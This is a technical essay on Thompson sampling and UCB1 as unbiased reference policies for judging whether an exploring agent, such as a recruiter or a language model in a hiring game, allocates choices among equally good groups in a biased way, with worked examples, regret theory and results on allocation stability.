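# Thompson sampling and UCB as reference policies for judging whether an exploring agent's allocations are biased

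## Allocation tasks and how Thompson sampling and UCB choose

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are algorithms for choosing repeatedly among options whose worth is unknown at the start. Statisticians and computer scientists developed them for jobs such as dividing patients between two treatments or deciding which advertisement to show on a web page. More recently, psychologists and AI researchers have used them as reference policies, which are standards for judging the choices of another agent, such as a recruiter or a language model that picks among groups of applicants. Such an agent learns as it goes, and it often ends up favouring one group even when all the groups are equally good. This may be partly due to prejudice and partly due to a lucky first hire. Running an algorithm that starts with no preference on the same task gives some idea of how lopsided the choices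 become from luck and learning alone.

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai et al. (2022) had online participants play a game set in an invented city where four groups live, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player needs help growing a business, and in each of 40 rounds picks one person from one of the groups. That person either helps, which earns a point worth one cent, or doesn't, and the player sees the result immediately. The next round brings new people from the same four groups. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of the game, in which the model matches candidates from made-up demographic groups to jobs and gets feedback on how they did.

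Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several levers and can learn what each one pays only by putting money in. Each lever is an arm, and in the games above, each arm is a group. A run is one complete play of the task, starting with no experience, and its allocation is the number of times each arm was picked. A run of 40 rounds with four arms might end with an allocation of 10, 10, 10, 10 or 31, 4, 3, 2.

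*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) begins with the simplest version of the task, the Bernoulli bandit. Each arm has a fixed success rate, and every pick of that arm succeeds with that probability, whatever happened before. The agent doesn't know the rates and sees results only from the arms it picks. This causes most of the difficulty, because the agent learns nothing about a group it never picks.

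Playing well means doing two things that get in each other's way. Exploitation is picking the group with the best record so far. Exploration is picking another group to find out whether it is better, at the risk of wasting the round. The usual measure of how well a policy (a rule for choosing the next arm from the record so far) balances the two is regret, the reward it loses on average by not always choosing the best arm. Write Δ for the gap between the best arm's success rate and the rate of some other arm. Then

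regret = the sum, over all arms, of Δ × the expected number of picks of that arm.

In one condition of Bai et al.'s game, the four groups had success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Over 40 rounds, a player who always picked the 0.9 group would expect 36 points, while one who picked each group ten times would expect 18. The difference of 18 points is the regret of spreading the picks evenly.

In the equal-arms condition, every group succeeded at a rate of 0.9. All the gaps are zero, so every way of choosing earns 36 points on average, including picking Tufa 40 times in a row. This condition matters most for judging bias because an agent can't justify a lopsided allocation by pointing to better results. The agent doesn't know that the groups are equal, so it has to choose as though there might be a difference worth finding.

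### Three things that "biased" can mean

Suppose a run in the equal-arms condition ends with 31 allocations to Tufa and 4, 3 and 2 to the other arms. Whether the agent is biased depends on what the person asking means by "biased".

An agent has a label preference if it tends to favour the same named arm run after run, before any evidence supports it. Bai et al. built one into some of their simulations by starting the algorithm as though one group already had a string of successes. Language models can have such preferences without being given them. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models explored much as a UCB rule does when the options had alphanumeric names, but exploited the names' associations when the names were meaningful. A habit of favouring the first option listed also counts, since position works as a kind of label. One run can't reveal a label preference, but repeated runs can. If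 the agent favours Tufa in 90 runs out of 100, something about Tufa is attracting it. If its favourites are spread about evenly over the four groups, the names probably have little to do with its choices.

Or the agent may explore too little. Its favourite could be Tufa in one run and Weki in the next, but each time it settles too soon. In Wu and colleagues' account of their results, a decision-maker who explores too little lets a few early observations shape its impression of an entire demographic group. Judging that an agent explores too little requires a standard. Sticking with the first pick is too little exploration when the arms might differ, and 40 rounds of pure exploration is too much. The main purpose of a reference policy is to show how much a sensible learner would explore between these extremes.

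Finally, the complaint may be about the result alone. Two picks out of 40 is a poor outcome for a group whose members were as good as anyone's, whether luck or prejudice caused it. Wu and colleagues call this allocational bias, "the unequal distribution of outcomes and opportunities". The relevant measure is concentration, the degree to which one run's choices go to few arms. Matching a reference policy would not answer this complaint, because the policy's own allocations may be just as unequal.

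An agent's label preference, how much it explores, and how unequal its allocations are can vary separately. An agent that always starts with Tufa and then rotates through the groups has a label preference but produces an even allocation. An agent that picks a group at random and then chooses it 40 times has no label preference, does no exploring, and produces the most unequal allocation possible. Thompson sampling and the standard UCB rule have no label preference by construction, as long as the programmer breaks ties at random. We have to work out from their rules how much they explore and how unequal their allocations are.

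### Thompson sampling, worked by hand

In 1933, W. R. Thompson proposed his rule for dividing effort between two arms in clinical trials. According to Russo and colleagues, academics largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades, though a few reinvented it.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates of each arm. The prior is the distribution before any data, and the posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule computes from the prior and the data so far. When each result is a success or a failure, a convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is called a uniform prior because it makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) starts every arm from this prior.

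1. For every arm, take the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), where S and F are that arm's successes and failures so far.
2. Draw one number at random from each of these distributions.
3. Pick the arm with the largest number.
4. Observe the result and add 1 to that arm's S or F. The other arms' distributions stay as they were.

The number drawn in step 2 is a plausible success rate, such as 0.83, not a simulated outcome. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Because the numbers come from the posterior, an arm's chance of being chosen in step 3 equals the probability, given the prior and the record, that it is the best arm. The rule therefore needs no separate setting for how much to explore.

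With four groups and no data, all four distributions are flat and each group has a 0.25 chance of being picked. Suppose the first pick is Reku and it succeeds. Reku's distribution becomes Beta(2,1), which has a mean of 0.67, while the others stay flat with a mean of 0.5. Reku is picked next if its draw, x, is larger than the draws from the three flat distributions. Each flat draw falls below x with probability x, so all three do with probability x³. Averaging x³ over Beta(2,1), whose density is 2x, gives Reku a 0.40 chance of being picked, which leaves 0.20 for each of the others. If Reku had failed, its distribution would be Beta(1,2), with density 2(1 − x), and the same calculation would give 0.10 for Reku and 0.30 for each of the others.

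After s successes and no failures, a group's distribution is Beta(s + 1, 1), which is also the distribution of the largest of s + 1 independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. An untried group's distribution is that of a single such draw. If Reku has s successes and no failures and is compared with three untried groups, there are s + 4 draws in total, and s + 1 of them are Reku's. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so Thompson sampling chooses Reku with probability (s + 1)/(s + 4).

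| Reku's record, the others untried | Distribution | Reku's chance of the next pick | Chance of each other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| no picks | Beta(1,1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 success | Beta(2,1) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 failure | Beta(1,2) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | Beta(2,2) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 successes | Beta(4,1) | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 9 successes | Beta(10,1) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | Beta(10,2) | 0.60 | 0.13 |

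In the fourth row, Reku has one success and one failure, so its expected rate is 0.5, the same as that of the untried groups. But Reku is less likely than each of them to get the next pick, because its distribution is narrower and produces fewer very high draws. When expected rates are equal, Thompson sampling tends to favour the options with less data.

Beta(10,1), the distribution in the row with nine successes, is also the starting distribution that Bai et al. gave the favoured group in their simulations with a built-in prejudice. The algorithm is therefore in the same state whether a run opens with nine straight successes for Reku or with a prejudice for Reku, and it behaves identically from there. Someone who saw only the later picks of a single run couldn't tell which had happened.

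In the equal-arms condition, with every success rate at 0.9, the second pick goes to the same group as the first with probability 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37, compared with 0.25 for random picking. This modest tilt reinforces itself because the favoured group gets more picks and most of them succeed. If the first two picks succeed, the chance that the first three all go to one group is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, against 0.06 for random picking. Uncertainty about the untried groups partly offsets this tilt. Suppose the algorithm had picked Reku so often that its rate of 0.9 was beyond doubt, and had never tried the others. Reku's draw would be about 0.9 every time and would beat the other three groups' uniform draws with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, so the untried groups would still get more than a quarter of the picks.

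This preference for uncertain arms is useful when the arms differ, as an example from Russo and colleagues shows. One arm has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, another has 400 in 1,000, and a third has 2 in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have about the same average, but the second is nearly certain to be worse than the first, while the third has had so few tries that it might turn out to be better.

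### UCB1, worked by hand

UCB rules reach for the same balance without priors or random draws. The standard one is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It picks every arm once. After that it gives each arm a score and picks the arm with the highest:

score = observed average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of picks so far in the run, n is the number of picks of the arm being scored, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favors arms with good records, and the second is a bonus for arms that have been tried little. The bonus shrinks each time the arm is picked and grows slowly while other arms are picked, because t keeps increasing. Its size comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a general inequality about averages, and is set so that the arm's true success rate very probably lies below the score. The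 score is therefore an upper confidence bound, which gives the policy its name. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the policy as optimistic, in that the bonus protects the best arm from being abandoned after an unlucky start.

This example again has four groups. Tufa fails in the opening pass, while the other three succeed then and every time after. After the opening four picks, every bonus is √(2 ln 4), about 1.67, so Tufa scores 0 + 1.67 and the others score 1 + 1.67. The next rounds are as follows, with ties going to the group further left.

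| Round | Tufa | Aima | Reku | Weki | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | Aima |
| 6 | 1.79 | 2.27 | 2.79 | 2.79 | Reku |
| 7 | 1.89 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.89 | Weki |
| 8 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | Aima |
| 9 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.44 | Reku |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.48 | Weki |

After ten rounds the split is 1, 3, 3, 3. The successful groups take turns because whichever of them has had the fewest picks has the largest bonus. Meanwhile, Tufa's score rises steadily. In round 14 it overtakes the others, at 2.26 against 2.13, and Tufa is picked a second time even though the others have never failed.

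Thompson sampling behaves differently in the same position, where each group has had one pick, Tufa has failed, and the other three succeed every time. Tufa's chance of being picked in round 5 is 1/28, or under 4 percent, and it falls as the others succeed more. Multiplying the chances across rounds gives a 79 percent probability that Tufa gets no further pick in a 40-round game. UCB1 returns to the unlucky group on a schedule that can be calculated in advance, while Thompson sampling returns to it by chance, if at all. The difference between the policies grows over a full run, with UCB1 staying close to an even split among equal arms and Thompson sampling often concentrating on one of them.

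UCB1 spreads its choices evenly in a short game largely because its bonus is large. After 40 rounds with ten picks of each option, the bonus is √(2 ln 40 / 10), or 0.86, while the averages can only range from 0 to 1. One or two extra failures therefore barely change the order of the scores. The bonus is large because Auer and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any rewards between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. They also tested UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts the bonus to the observed variance and caps it at √(ln t / 4n), about a third of the original. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. In the example above, UCB1-Tuned would not return to Tufa within 40 rounds, because Tufa's score would reach at most 0.96 and the others would never drop below 1. The run would end with one pick for Tufa and 13 for each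 of the other options. Any claim that UCB spreads its choices evenly should therefore specify the version.

Unlike Thompson sampling, UCB1 always makes the same pick from the same record, except when ties are broken at random. Its only input is rewards, as *Semantic Bandits* points out, so the names of the options can't influence it. But all the arms are tied at the start, and more ties occur as they take turns. A program that breaks these ties by list order will start every run with the same group, a small label preference introduced by the programmer. Russo and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations of a related rule by ranking the arms at random before each run.

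Thompson sampling, by contrast, can make different picks from an identical record, so a single run is a poor standard. A researcher needs the reference distribution, the spread of allocations that the policy produces over many runs of the same task. UCB1 also has a reference distribution, because successes and failures vary from run to run, but in the equal-arms condition it is much narrower than Thompson sampling's.

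Thompson sampling's randomness is an advantage when feedback is delayed, as it is for a recruiter who may wait months to learn how a hire worked out. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments in which Thompson sampling handled delayed or batched feedback better than other methods. They suggest that an algorithm that draws afresh each round is unlikely to stay stuck with an early bad decision while it waits for results. This advantage doesn't apply in the 40-round game, where results come at once.

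### Greedy choice, Bayes-UCB and random assignment

Three other policies turn up often enough in comparisons to need a description.

Greedy choice picks the group with the highest expected success rate and never explores on purpose. With uniform priors, a success on the first try raises the chosen group's expected rate to 0.67 while the others stay at 0.5, and greedy choice stays with that group until its failures equal its successes. If the group's true success rate is 0.9, there is only a one in nine chance that this ever happens.

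Bayes-UCB keeps the same posteriors as Thompson sampling, but instead of drawing a random value from each one, it computes a high quantile and picks the arm whose quantile is highest. In round t, the true rate has a probability of about 1/t of exceeding that quantile. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, found that its regret is about the same as Thompson sampling's, sometimes slightly lower and sometimes slightly higher. Bayes-UCB gives an unlucky group fewer further chances than UCB1 does. In the Tufa example, it would never return to Tufa while the other groups kept succeeding.

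Random assignment gives every group the same chance in every round and ignores the results. It has no label preference and always explores, but it loses 18 points in the game with unequal groups. Even without a label preference, a single run seldom gives each group exactly ten picks. A group typically gets two or three more or fewer.

### What the regret guarantees cover

Thompson sampling and UCB1 owe much of their standing to theorems about regret. The benchmark for these theorems is a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins, who showed that any policy that does reasonably well on every problem must keep picking each inferior arm, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Regret must therefore grow at least logarithmically, and a policy that achieves logarithmic growth is as good as possible up to a constant factor. This growth is slow, since going from 1,000 rounds to a million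 only doubles the logarithm.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 meets this standard at every point in the run, where earlier results had mostly covered the distant future. After n picks its expected regret is at most

8 × (the sum of ln n / Δ over the inferior arms) + (1 + π²/3) × (the sum of the gaps Δ).

Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling nearly eighty years after Thompson proposed it, improving on weaker guarantees. For two arms, their bound on expected regret after T rounds is of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³. For more arms, their bound is still logarithmic in T but has a much worse dependence on the gaps than UCB1's. A follow-up, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), added a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms, which doesn't depend on the gaps. These theorems treat the true success rates as fixed and unknown, so they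 don't require the algorithm's uniform prior to be correct and can be compared directly with the UCB results.

The theorems are informative only for long runs. For Bai et al.'s unequal rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and n = 40, the UCB1 formula gives an upper bound on regret of about 168 points. The largest possible regret in that game is 32, from picking the 0.1 group every time, so the bound is true but rules out nothing at 40 rounds. Auer and colleagues ran their own experiments for 100,000 plays. In a 40-round hiring game, the case for either policy has to come from simulation or from the logic of the rule.

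A more basic limit is that neither guarantee favours an even split among equal arms. Regret measures lost reward, and the theorems bound it by limiting how often a policy picks an inferior arm. In the equal-arms condition no arm is inferior, so every agent has zero regret, whether it picks Tufa 40 times out of 40 or rotates among the arms. UCB1 does split its picks nearly evenly among equal arms, but this is a by-product of its bonus and the proof doesn't require it.

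The proofs deal with ties only briefly. Agrawal and Goyal assume a single best arm and note that this loses no generality, because adding equally good arms can only lower the expected regret. Auer and colleagues call the lowest-numbered of the tied arms "optimal". Both simplifications are sound for bounding regret, but they set aside the case that matters to a researcher who wants to know how an unprejudiced learner would divide its picks among four equally good groups.

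Ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB1 have no term for equal treatment, but one can be added. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* for a different task, in which the arms are classifiers or human experts and the aim is to find the one to rely on. They score each arm by its accuracy, minus a weight λ times the gap in how it treats two subgroups, minus the cost of consulting it. Regret then splits into accuracy, fairness and cost parts, and they prove bounds for a version of Thompson sampling that takes all three into account. They describe λ as a policy preference about how much accuracy the people in charge would give up for fairness, not as something to estimate from data. Their fairness term concerns the predictions an arm makes, so a hiring game would need a different one, based on how often each group gets picked.

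## What theory says when all groups are equally good

The regret theorems don't determine how an unprejudiced learner would divide its picks among equally good groups, so we have to derive that from the Thompson sampling and UCB rules. The derivation is easiest in the two extreme cases, where everybody helps or nobody does.

### When every pick succeeds

Suppose everyone the agent picks turns out to help, whichever group they come from. The argument that gave Reku's chances against three untried groups then works for any record. A group with s successes counts as s + 1 uniform draws, so after n picks the four groups hold n + 4 draws between them, and each is equally likely to be the largest. Thompson sampling therefore picks a given group with probability

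(the group's successes + 1) / (n + 4)

With K groups, the 4 becomes K.

Probability theorists call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with four balls of different colours. At each step, you draw one ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. Each colour is a group and each draw is a pick.

The urn has a surprising property: after 40 draws, every possible split is equally likely. To see why, take one particular order of picks that leaves the groups with a, b, c and d picks. Its probability is a product of 40 fractions. The denominators run from 4 up to 43, because the urn gains one ball per draw. Tufa's numerators are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a, wherever in the run its picks happen to fall, and the other groups' numerators follow the same pattern. So the probability of that order is

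a! b! c! d! / (4 × 5 × … × 43)

There are 40! / (a! b! c! d!) orders that end in the same split. When we multiply the two expressions, the factorials of a, b, c and d cancel, leaving a probability of 1/12,341 for every split. So 10, 10, 10, 10 is as likely as 31, 4, 3, 2 or 40 straight picks of Tufa.

Very few of the 12,341 splits are close to even. In 6,160 of them, one group has more than half the picks, so this happens in about 50 percent of runs. UCB1 instead picks the groups in turn, as it did with the successful groups in the ten-round example. The table compares the two policies with random assignment over 40 successful picks.

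| | Thompson sampling | Random assignment | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average picks for the run's favourite | 21.4 | about 13 | 10 |
| Some group gets more than 20 picks | 49.9% | 0.07% | never |
| Some group gets two picks or fewer | 64% | 0.4% | never |
| Some group gets no picks at all | 26% | 0.004% | never |

A longer run doesn't even out the shares. They settle towards a random split, with every possible split among the four groups equally likely. The largest share then averages ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48, or about 52 percent, and the others average 27, 15 and 6 percent. Each group is equally likely to get the largest share, so the concentration comes entirely from early luck in which groups the algorithm drew, not from a preference for any label.

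The effect of that luck doesn't fade. If Tufa gets seven of the first ten picks, its chance of getting the eleventh is 8/14, or 57 percent. Averaged over all the ways the picks in between could go, its chance of getting the fortieth or the thousandth is also 57 percent.

### When every pick fails

At the other extreme, Thompson sampling corrects itself. A group with f failures and no successes has the distribution Beta(1, f + 1), which is the distribution of the smallest of f + 1 uniform draws. With two groups, the one that holds the smallest draw of all loses the comparison, and the group with more failures has more chances to hold it. If the groups have f₁ and f₂ failures, the next pick goes to the first with probability

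(f₂ + 1) / (f₁ + f₂ + 2)

In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) used this formula to prove that each group's share tends to one half.

The correction is strong even in a short game. If there are two groups and all 40 picks fail, the formula gives the first group's number of picks a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 3.2 if a coin flip decided each pick. If all 40 picks succeeded, the standard deviation would be 11.8, because every number from 0 to 40 would be equally likely. UCB1 also alternates between the groups when every pick fails, since both averages stay at 0.

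Thompson sampling behaves differently at the two extremes because of its uniform prior, which seems neutral but gives an untried group an expected success rate of one half. Where people usually help, a group looks better once the agent has tried it, so early choices lean towards groups the agent already knows. Early choices lean away from those groups where people usually don't help, because trying a group makes it look worse. If the success rate is exactly one half, the second pick is no more likely to repeat the first than it would be under random assignment.

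### Success rates between 0 and 1

Kalvit and Zeevi's theorem about Thompson sampling covers only two arms whose success rates are both exactly 0 or both exactly 1. Real tasks have rates in between, where the theory is less complete than later summaries suggest. For those rates, Kalvit and Zeevi simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 picks each. As the success rate rose from 0, the distribution of one arm's share changed quickly from a spike at one half to something nearly flat. They say that their proof relies heavily on outcomes that never vary and can't be extended to the general case, which they leave open.

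*Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) describes this work as showing a uniform limit for two Bernoulli arms with equal means, but omits the restriction on those means. The limit isn't uniform when both arms have a success rate of 0. For rates between 0 and 1, the histograms suggest a uniform limit, but no theorem establishes it. Halder and colleagues' own simulation also suggests a uniform limit for a version of Thompson sampling that uses normal distributions instead of beta distributions. They ran it 10,000 times on two arms, with 10,000 picks per run. When one arm was better, each arm's number of picks varied little between runs. When the arms were equal, the first arm's share looked as if it had been drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

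Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved that in the normal version, the number of times an arm is picked becomes predictable in long runs if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the picks keep varying from run to run, however long the runs are. Each tied arm's share has the same distribution, which depends only on how many arms are tied.

Han's equations track each tied arm's share of the picks and its accumulated luck, meaning the total amount by which its results have exceeded or fallen short of their average. Together these determine the arm's chance of being picked next, and its share drifts towards that chance. Old luck counts for less as the run gets longer, while new picks add new luck in proportion to how often the arm is picked. On a logarithmic clock, where every tenfold increase in rounds takes the same time, none of these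 effects weakens. The shares therefore never settle, as they do in each run of the urn, and they can move about as much between rounds 10,000 and 100,000 as between rounds 1,000 and 10,000. When results vary, a run's favourite arm can still lose its lead, but this may take a very long time.

Han's theorem also applies to some agents that see only successes and failures. It requires the noise to have a fixed mean and variance but not to be normal, and success-or-failure results meet that condition if all groups have the same success rate, strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem then covers the normal version of Thompson sampling, as long as the programmer gives it the right noise level. It doesn't cover the usual version, which uses beta distributions. After many picks a beta distribution is close to a normal one of about the same width, so the two versions probably don't behave very differently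 in the long run, but Han lists a full account for Bernoulli results as an open question. For a game of fixed length, a researcher can simulate the beta version to see how it allocates its picks.

### Why UCB1 evens out, and how slowly

Kalvit and Zeevi's results for UCB are much more general. They studied the rule with bonus √(ρ ln t / n), where ρ controls how much the policy explores and UCB1 has ρ = 2. With two equally good arms and any ρ above 1, each arm's share tends to one half, whatever the success rate. With K equally good arms, each share tends to 1/K, but their proof needs ρ to exceed a threshold that depends on K. They conjectured that the threshold is unnecessary. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) have since shown in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that the split is also even for UCB1 with success-or-failure outcomes and any number of tied arms.

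Thompson sampling and UCB1 treat equally good groups differently because UCB1 explores more relative to the size of chance differences between them. Suppose two equal groups have had n picks each. Their observed averages will differ by about σ/√n through luck alone, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Thompson sampling's distributions are also about σ/√n wide, so however large n becomes, the luckier group's lead is a sizeable fraction of that width and keeps making that group more likely to be picked next. UCB1's bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of picks, and it exceeds the typical lead by a factor that grows with t. A modest difference in the number of picks is therefore enough to cancel the lead under UCB1, and the two groups receive roughly equal numbers of picks.

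This is only approximate, because the factor grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Wang and colleagues estimate how often each group is picked by finding the split that would make all the UCB scores equal, given the averages so far. For two groups with success rates of 0.5, this gives Tufa's share a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. Coin flips would give half a point, and a flat distribution like the one in Thompson sampling's urn gives 29. After a million rounds, UCB1's figure is still nearly 7. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that earlier researchers thought UCB had no fixed limit because it converges so slowly.

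UCB's allocation also changes smoothly when the groups aren't quite equal. Kalvit and Zeevi give a formula for the better arm's share, λ, when the gap between two arms is Δ and the run has n rounds:

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ × √(n / (ρ ln n))

Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 gives the better arm about 58 percent of the picks when the gap is one percentage point, and about 81 percent when the gap is five points. These are limiting values for long runs, so they shouldn't be used to predict a 40-round game. They show that UCB1 divides picks between nearly equal arms much as it does between equal ones. Kalvit and Zeevi think this matters for online platforms that hand out similar tasks to similar workers. Such a platform may want similar workers to get similar amounts of work in practically every run, not just on average over many runs.

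### The price of a predictable split

UCB1 has a property called stability, which Thompson sampling lacks. A policy is stable if each arm's number of picks, divided by some non-random number that grows with the run, tends to 1. Lai and Wei introduced the condition in 1982 because it lets analysts use ordinary confidence intervals on data that an adaptive policy collected. Stability also helps in judging bias, because the reference distribution under a stable policy narrows as the task gets longer. A long enough task can therefore make even a moderate departure stand out. When groups tie under the normal version of Thompson sampling, the reference distribution stays wide however long the task is.

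Not all UCB-type rules are stable. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) studies the MOSS family, a set of UCB-type rules whose worst-case regret grows at the slowest rate any policy can achieve, slightly slower than UCB1's. These rules are unstable. Han's explanation fits the comparison between luck and bonus, because the exploration bonus in these rules doesn't grow relative to the noise, so luck still affects the allocations, as it does in Thompson sampling.

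There is a general trade-off between low regret and predictable allocations. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) measured a policy's unpredictability by the standard deviation of the number of times it picks an arm, using the arm that varies most. They proved that worst-case regret over T rounds, multiplied by the worst-case standard deviation, must grow at least as fast as T^(3/2). A policy whose worst-case regret grows as √T, the slowest possible rate, therefore has a worst-case standard deviation proportional to T, so in that case its shares differ substantially from run to run. Any policy that learns at all, meaning that its worst-case regret grows more slowly than T, must in its worst case be less predictable than choosing arms by coin flip, which has a standard deviation that grows as √T.

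*Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that this lower bound applies to policies that treat identical arms symmetrically, which rules out a label preference. It also notes that two algorithms can have similar regret and very different allocations. So some variation in who gets picked results from learning efficiently, even without favouring any name, and a designer can reduce it only by exploring more. This makes a lopsided run weaker evidence of prejudice. It doesn't show that Thompson sampling is lopsided by the right amount, since UCB1 is much less lopsided and its guarantee is only slightly worse.

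A designer can also stabilize Thompson sampling by widening the distributions it draws from. Halder and colleagues multiplied the variance of those distributions by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. They proved that two tied arms then get half the picks each, and that the bound on regret rises by at most about the same factor. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) extends the result to any number of tied arms and shows that adding a UCB-style bonus to each arm's average has the same effect.

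The widening makes small differences in the averages unimportant compared with the spread of the draws. With two tied arms, each pick becomes close to a coin flip. With three or more, an arm that has been picked less often has a wider distribution than the others, so it produces the highest draw more often and catches up. The widening factor can grow extremely slowly, for example as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of T, which shows how far these theorems are from describing a 40-round game. The modified rule also lacks the property that made Thompson sampling attractive as a standard of reasonable belief, because an arm's chance of being picked no longer equals the probability that it is the best.

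### What the learner ends up believing

An agent that picks some groups more often than others collects more evidence about them, and the evidence it collects is also biased. A group that starts unluckily gets picked less, so its bad record has less chance to improve. A group that starts luckily gets picked more, and its record falls back towards its true average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this asymmetry makes the observed average of any given group too low on average. Their proof requires that a better record never makes a group less likely to be picked, all else being equal, and that when the policy passes over a group, that group's record doesn't affect which of the others it picks.

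They illustrate the effect with a three-round game between two groups. The agent picks each group once, then gives the third pick to the group with the better result, or to the first group if the results are the same. For success rates μ₁ and μ₂, the error in the first group's average is

−½ × μ₁ × (1 − μ₁) × μ₂

If both rates are 0.9, the first group's average comes out at 0.86 instead of 0.90, but the error depends on how many picks the group gets. The first group gets the third pick unless it failed and the other group succeeded, so whenever it ends with one pick, its average is 0. When it ends with two picks, its average is 0.94. Someone comparing the groups' records after such a game would find that groups with few picks look bad and groups with many look slightly better than they are, although they differ only by luck.

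Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express the error in one line:

average error = − (covariance of the arm's observed average and its number of picks) / (expected number of picks)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If a group is picked more often when its record is good, the covariance is positive and the average is too low. Under random assignment, the number of picks doesn't depend on the results, so the error is zero. Shin and colleagues confirm that the downward error occurs under UCB rules and Thompson sampling with beta distributions, for a group chosen in advance and a run of fixed length.

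Both restrictions matter when studying bias. Looking at each run's favourite means choosing the group after seeing the data, which pushes the error upwards. Stopping the run once some group has done well enough also pushes it upwards. Shin and colleagues proved that for one algorithm, lil'UCB, which stops when one arm has received far more picks than the rest, the average of the arm it reports is always too high. In general, upward and downward errors offset each other, and which is larger depends on the procedure.

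Wang and colleagues found that the downward error under UCB1 matters most when arms are tied. For an inferior arm, the error is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty from having few observations, and for a single best arm it is negligible. For tied arms, it shrinks only slightly faster than the ordinary uncertainty does, so more data removes it very slowly. In one of their examples, three arms tie for best over 1,000 rounds, and a test of whether one of them falls below its true value has a false alarm risk of about 6.8 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. The errors nearly cancel in a test for a difference in either direction, so the distortion mostly affects an analyst who tests only whether a group is worse.

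Their formulas don't cover Thompson sampling, but Han's simulations for the normal version suggest a bigger effect. With four tied arms, the median error in an arm's average is −0.34 standard errors, compared with 0 for ordinary data. The errors are also lopsided. The lowest 2.5 percent are at least 2.52 standard errors below zero, and the highest 2.5 percent are at least 1.82 above, compared with 1.96 on each side for ordinary data.

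The beliefs inside Thompson sampling differ from these averages because they include the prior. The expected rate for a group is 0.50 after no picks and 0.33 after one failure. If the true rate is 0.9, both figures are far too low, and they are most likely to persist for a group the algorithm has stopped picking. If the true rate is 0.1, both are too high, and the algorithm soon tries the group again and corrects its estimate. An unprejudiced learner can therefore finish a run in the equal-arms condition rating some groups well below others. Such ratings don't prove that the learner started with a low opinion of those groups.

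### An optimal learner can give up for good

UCB1 and Thompson sampling can still return to a group however long it has gone unpicked. But economists have known since the 1970s that an agent can abandon a group without being irrational or prejudiced.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns only from sales at the price currently on offer. The seller values present profit above future profit and follows the best possible policy given that preference, but may still never find out which price is better and may settle permanently on the worse one. Economists call this incomplete learning. Kalvit and Zeevi borrow the term for Thompson sampling's uneven splits, though when the arms are equal there is no worse arm to settle on.

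A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the agent knows that Aima succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and has a uniform prior for Tufa, whose true rate is 0.8. Points in each round are worth 90 percent as much as points in the round before, so one point in every future round is worth 9 points now. Tufa fails twice. Its expected rate is now 0.25, so trying it again yields 0.25 fewer points on average than picking Aima. One more try could at most reveal Tufa's true rate exactly, which under the agent's beliefs would be worth an average of 0.016 points per round, or 0.14 points in total. That is less than the 0.25 points lost, so the best policy is to pick Aima. Picking Aima teaches the agent nothing new about either group, so the same reasoning holds in every later round.

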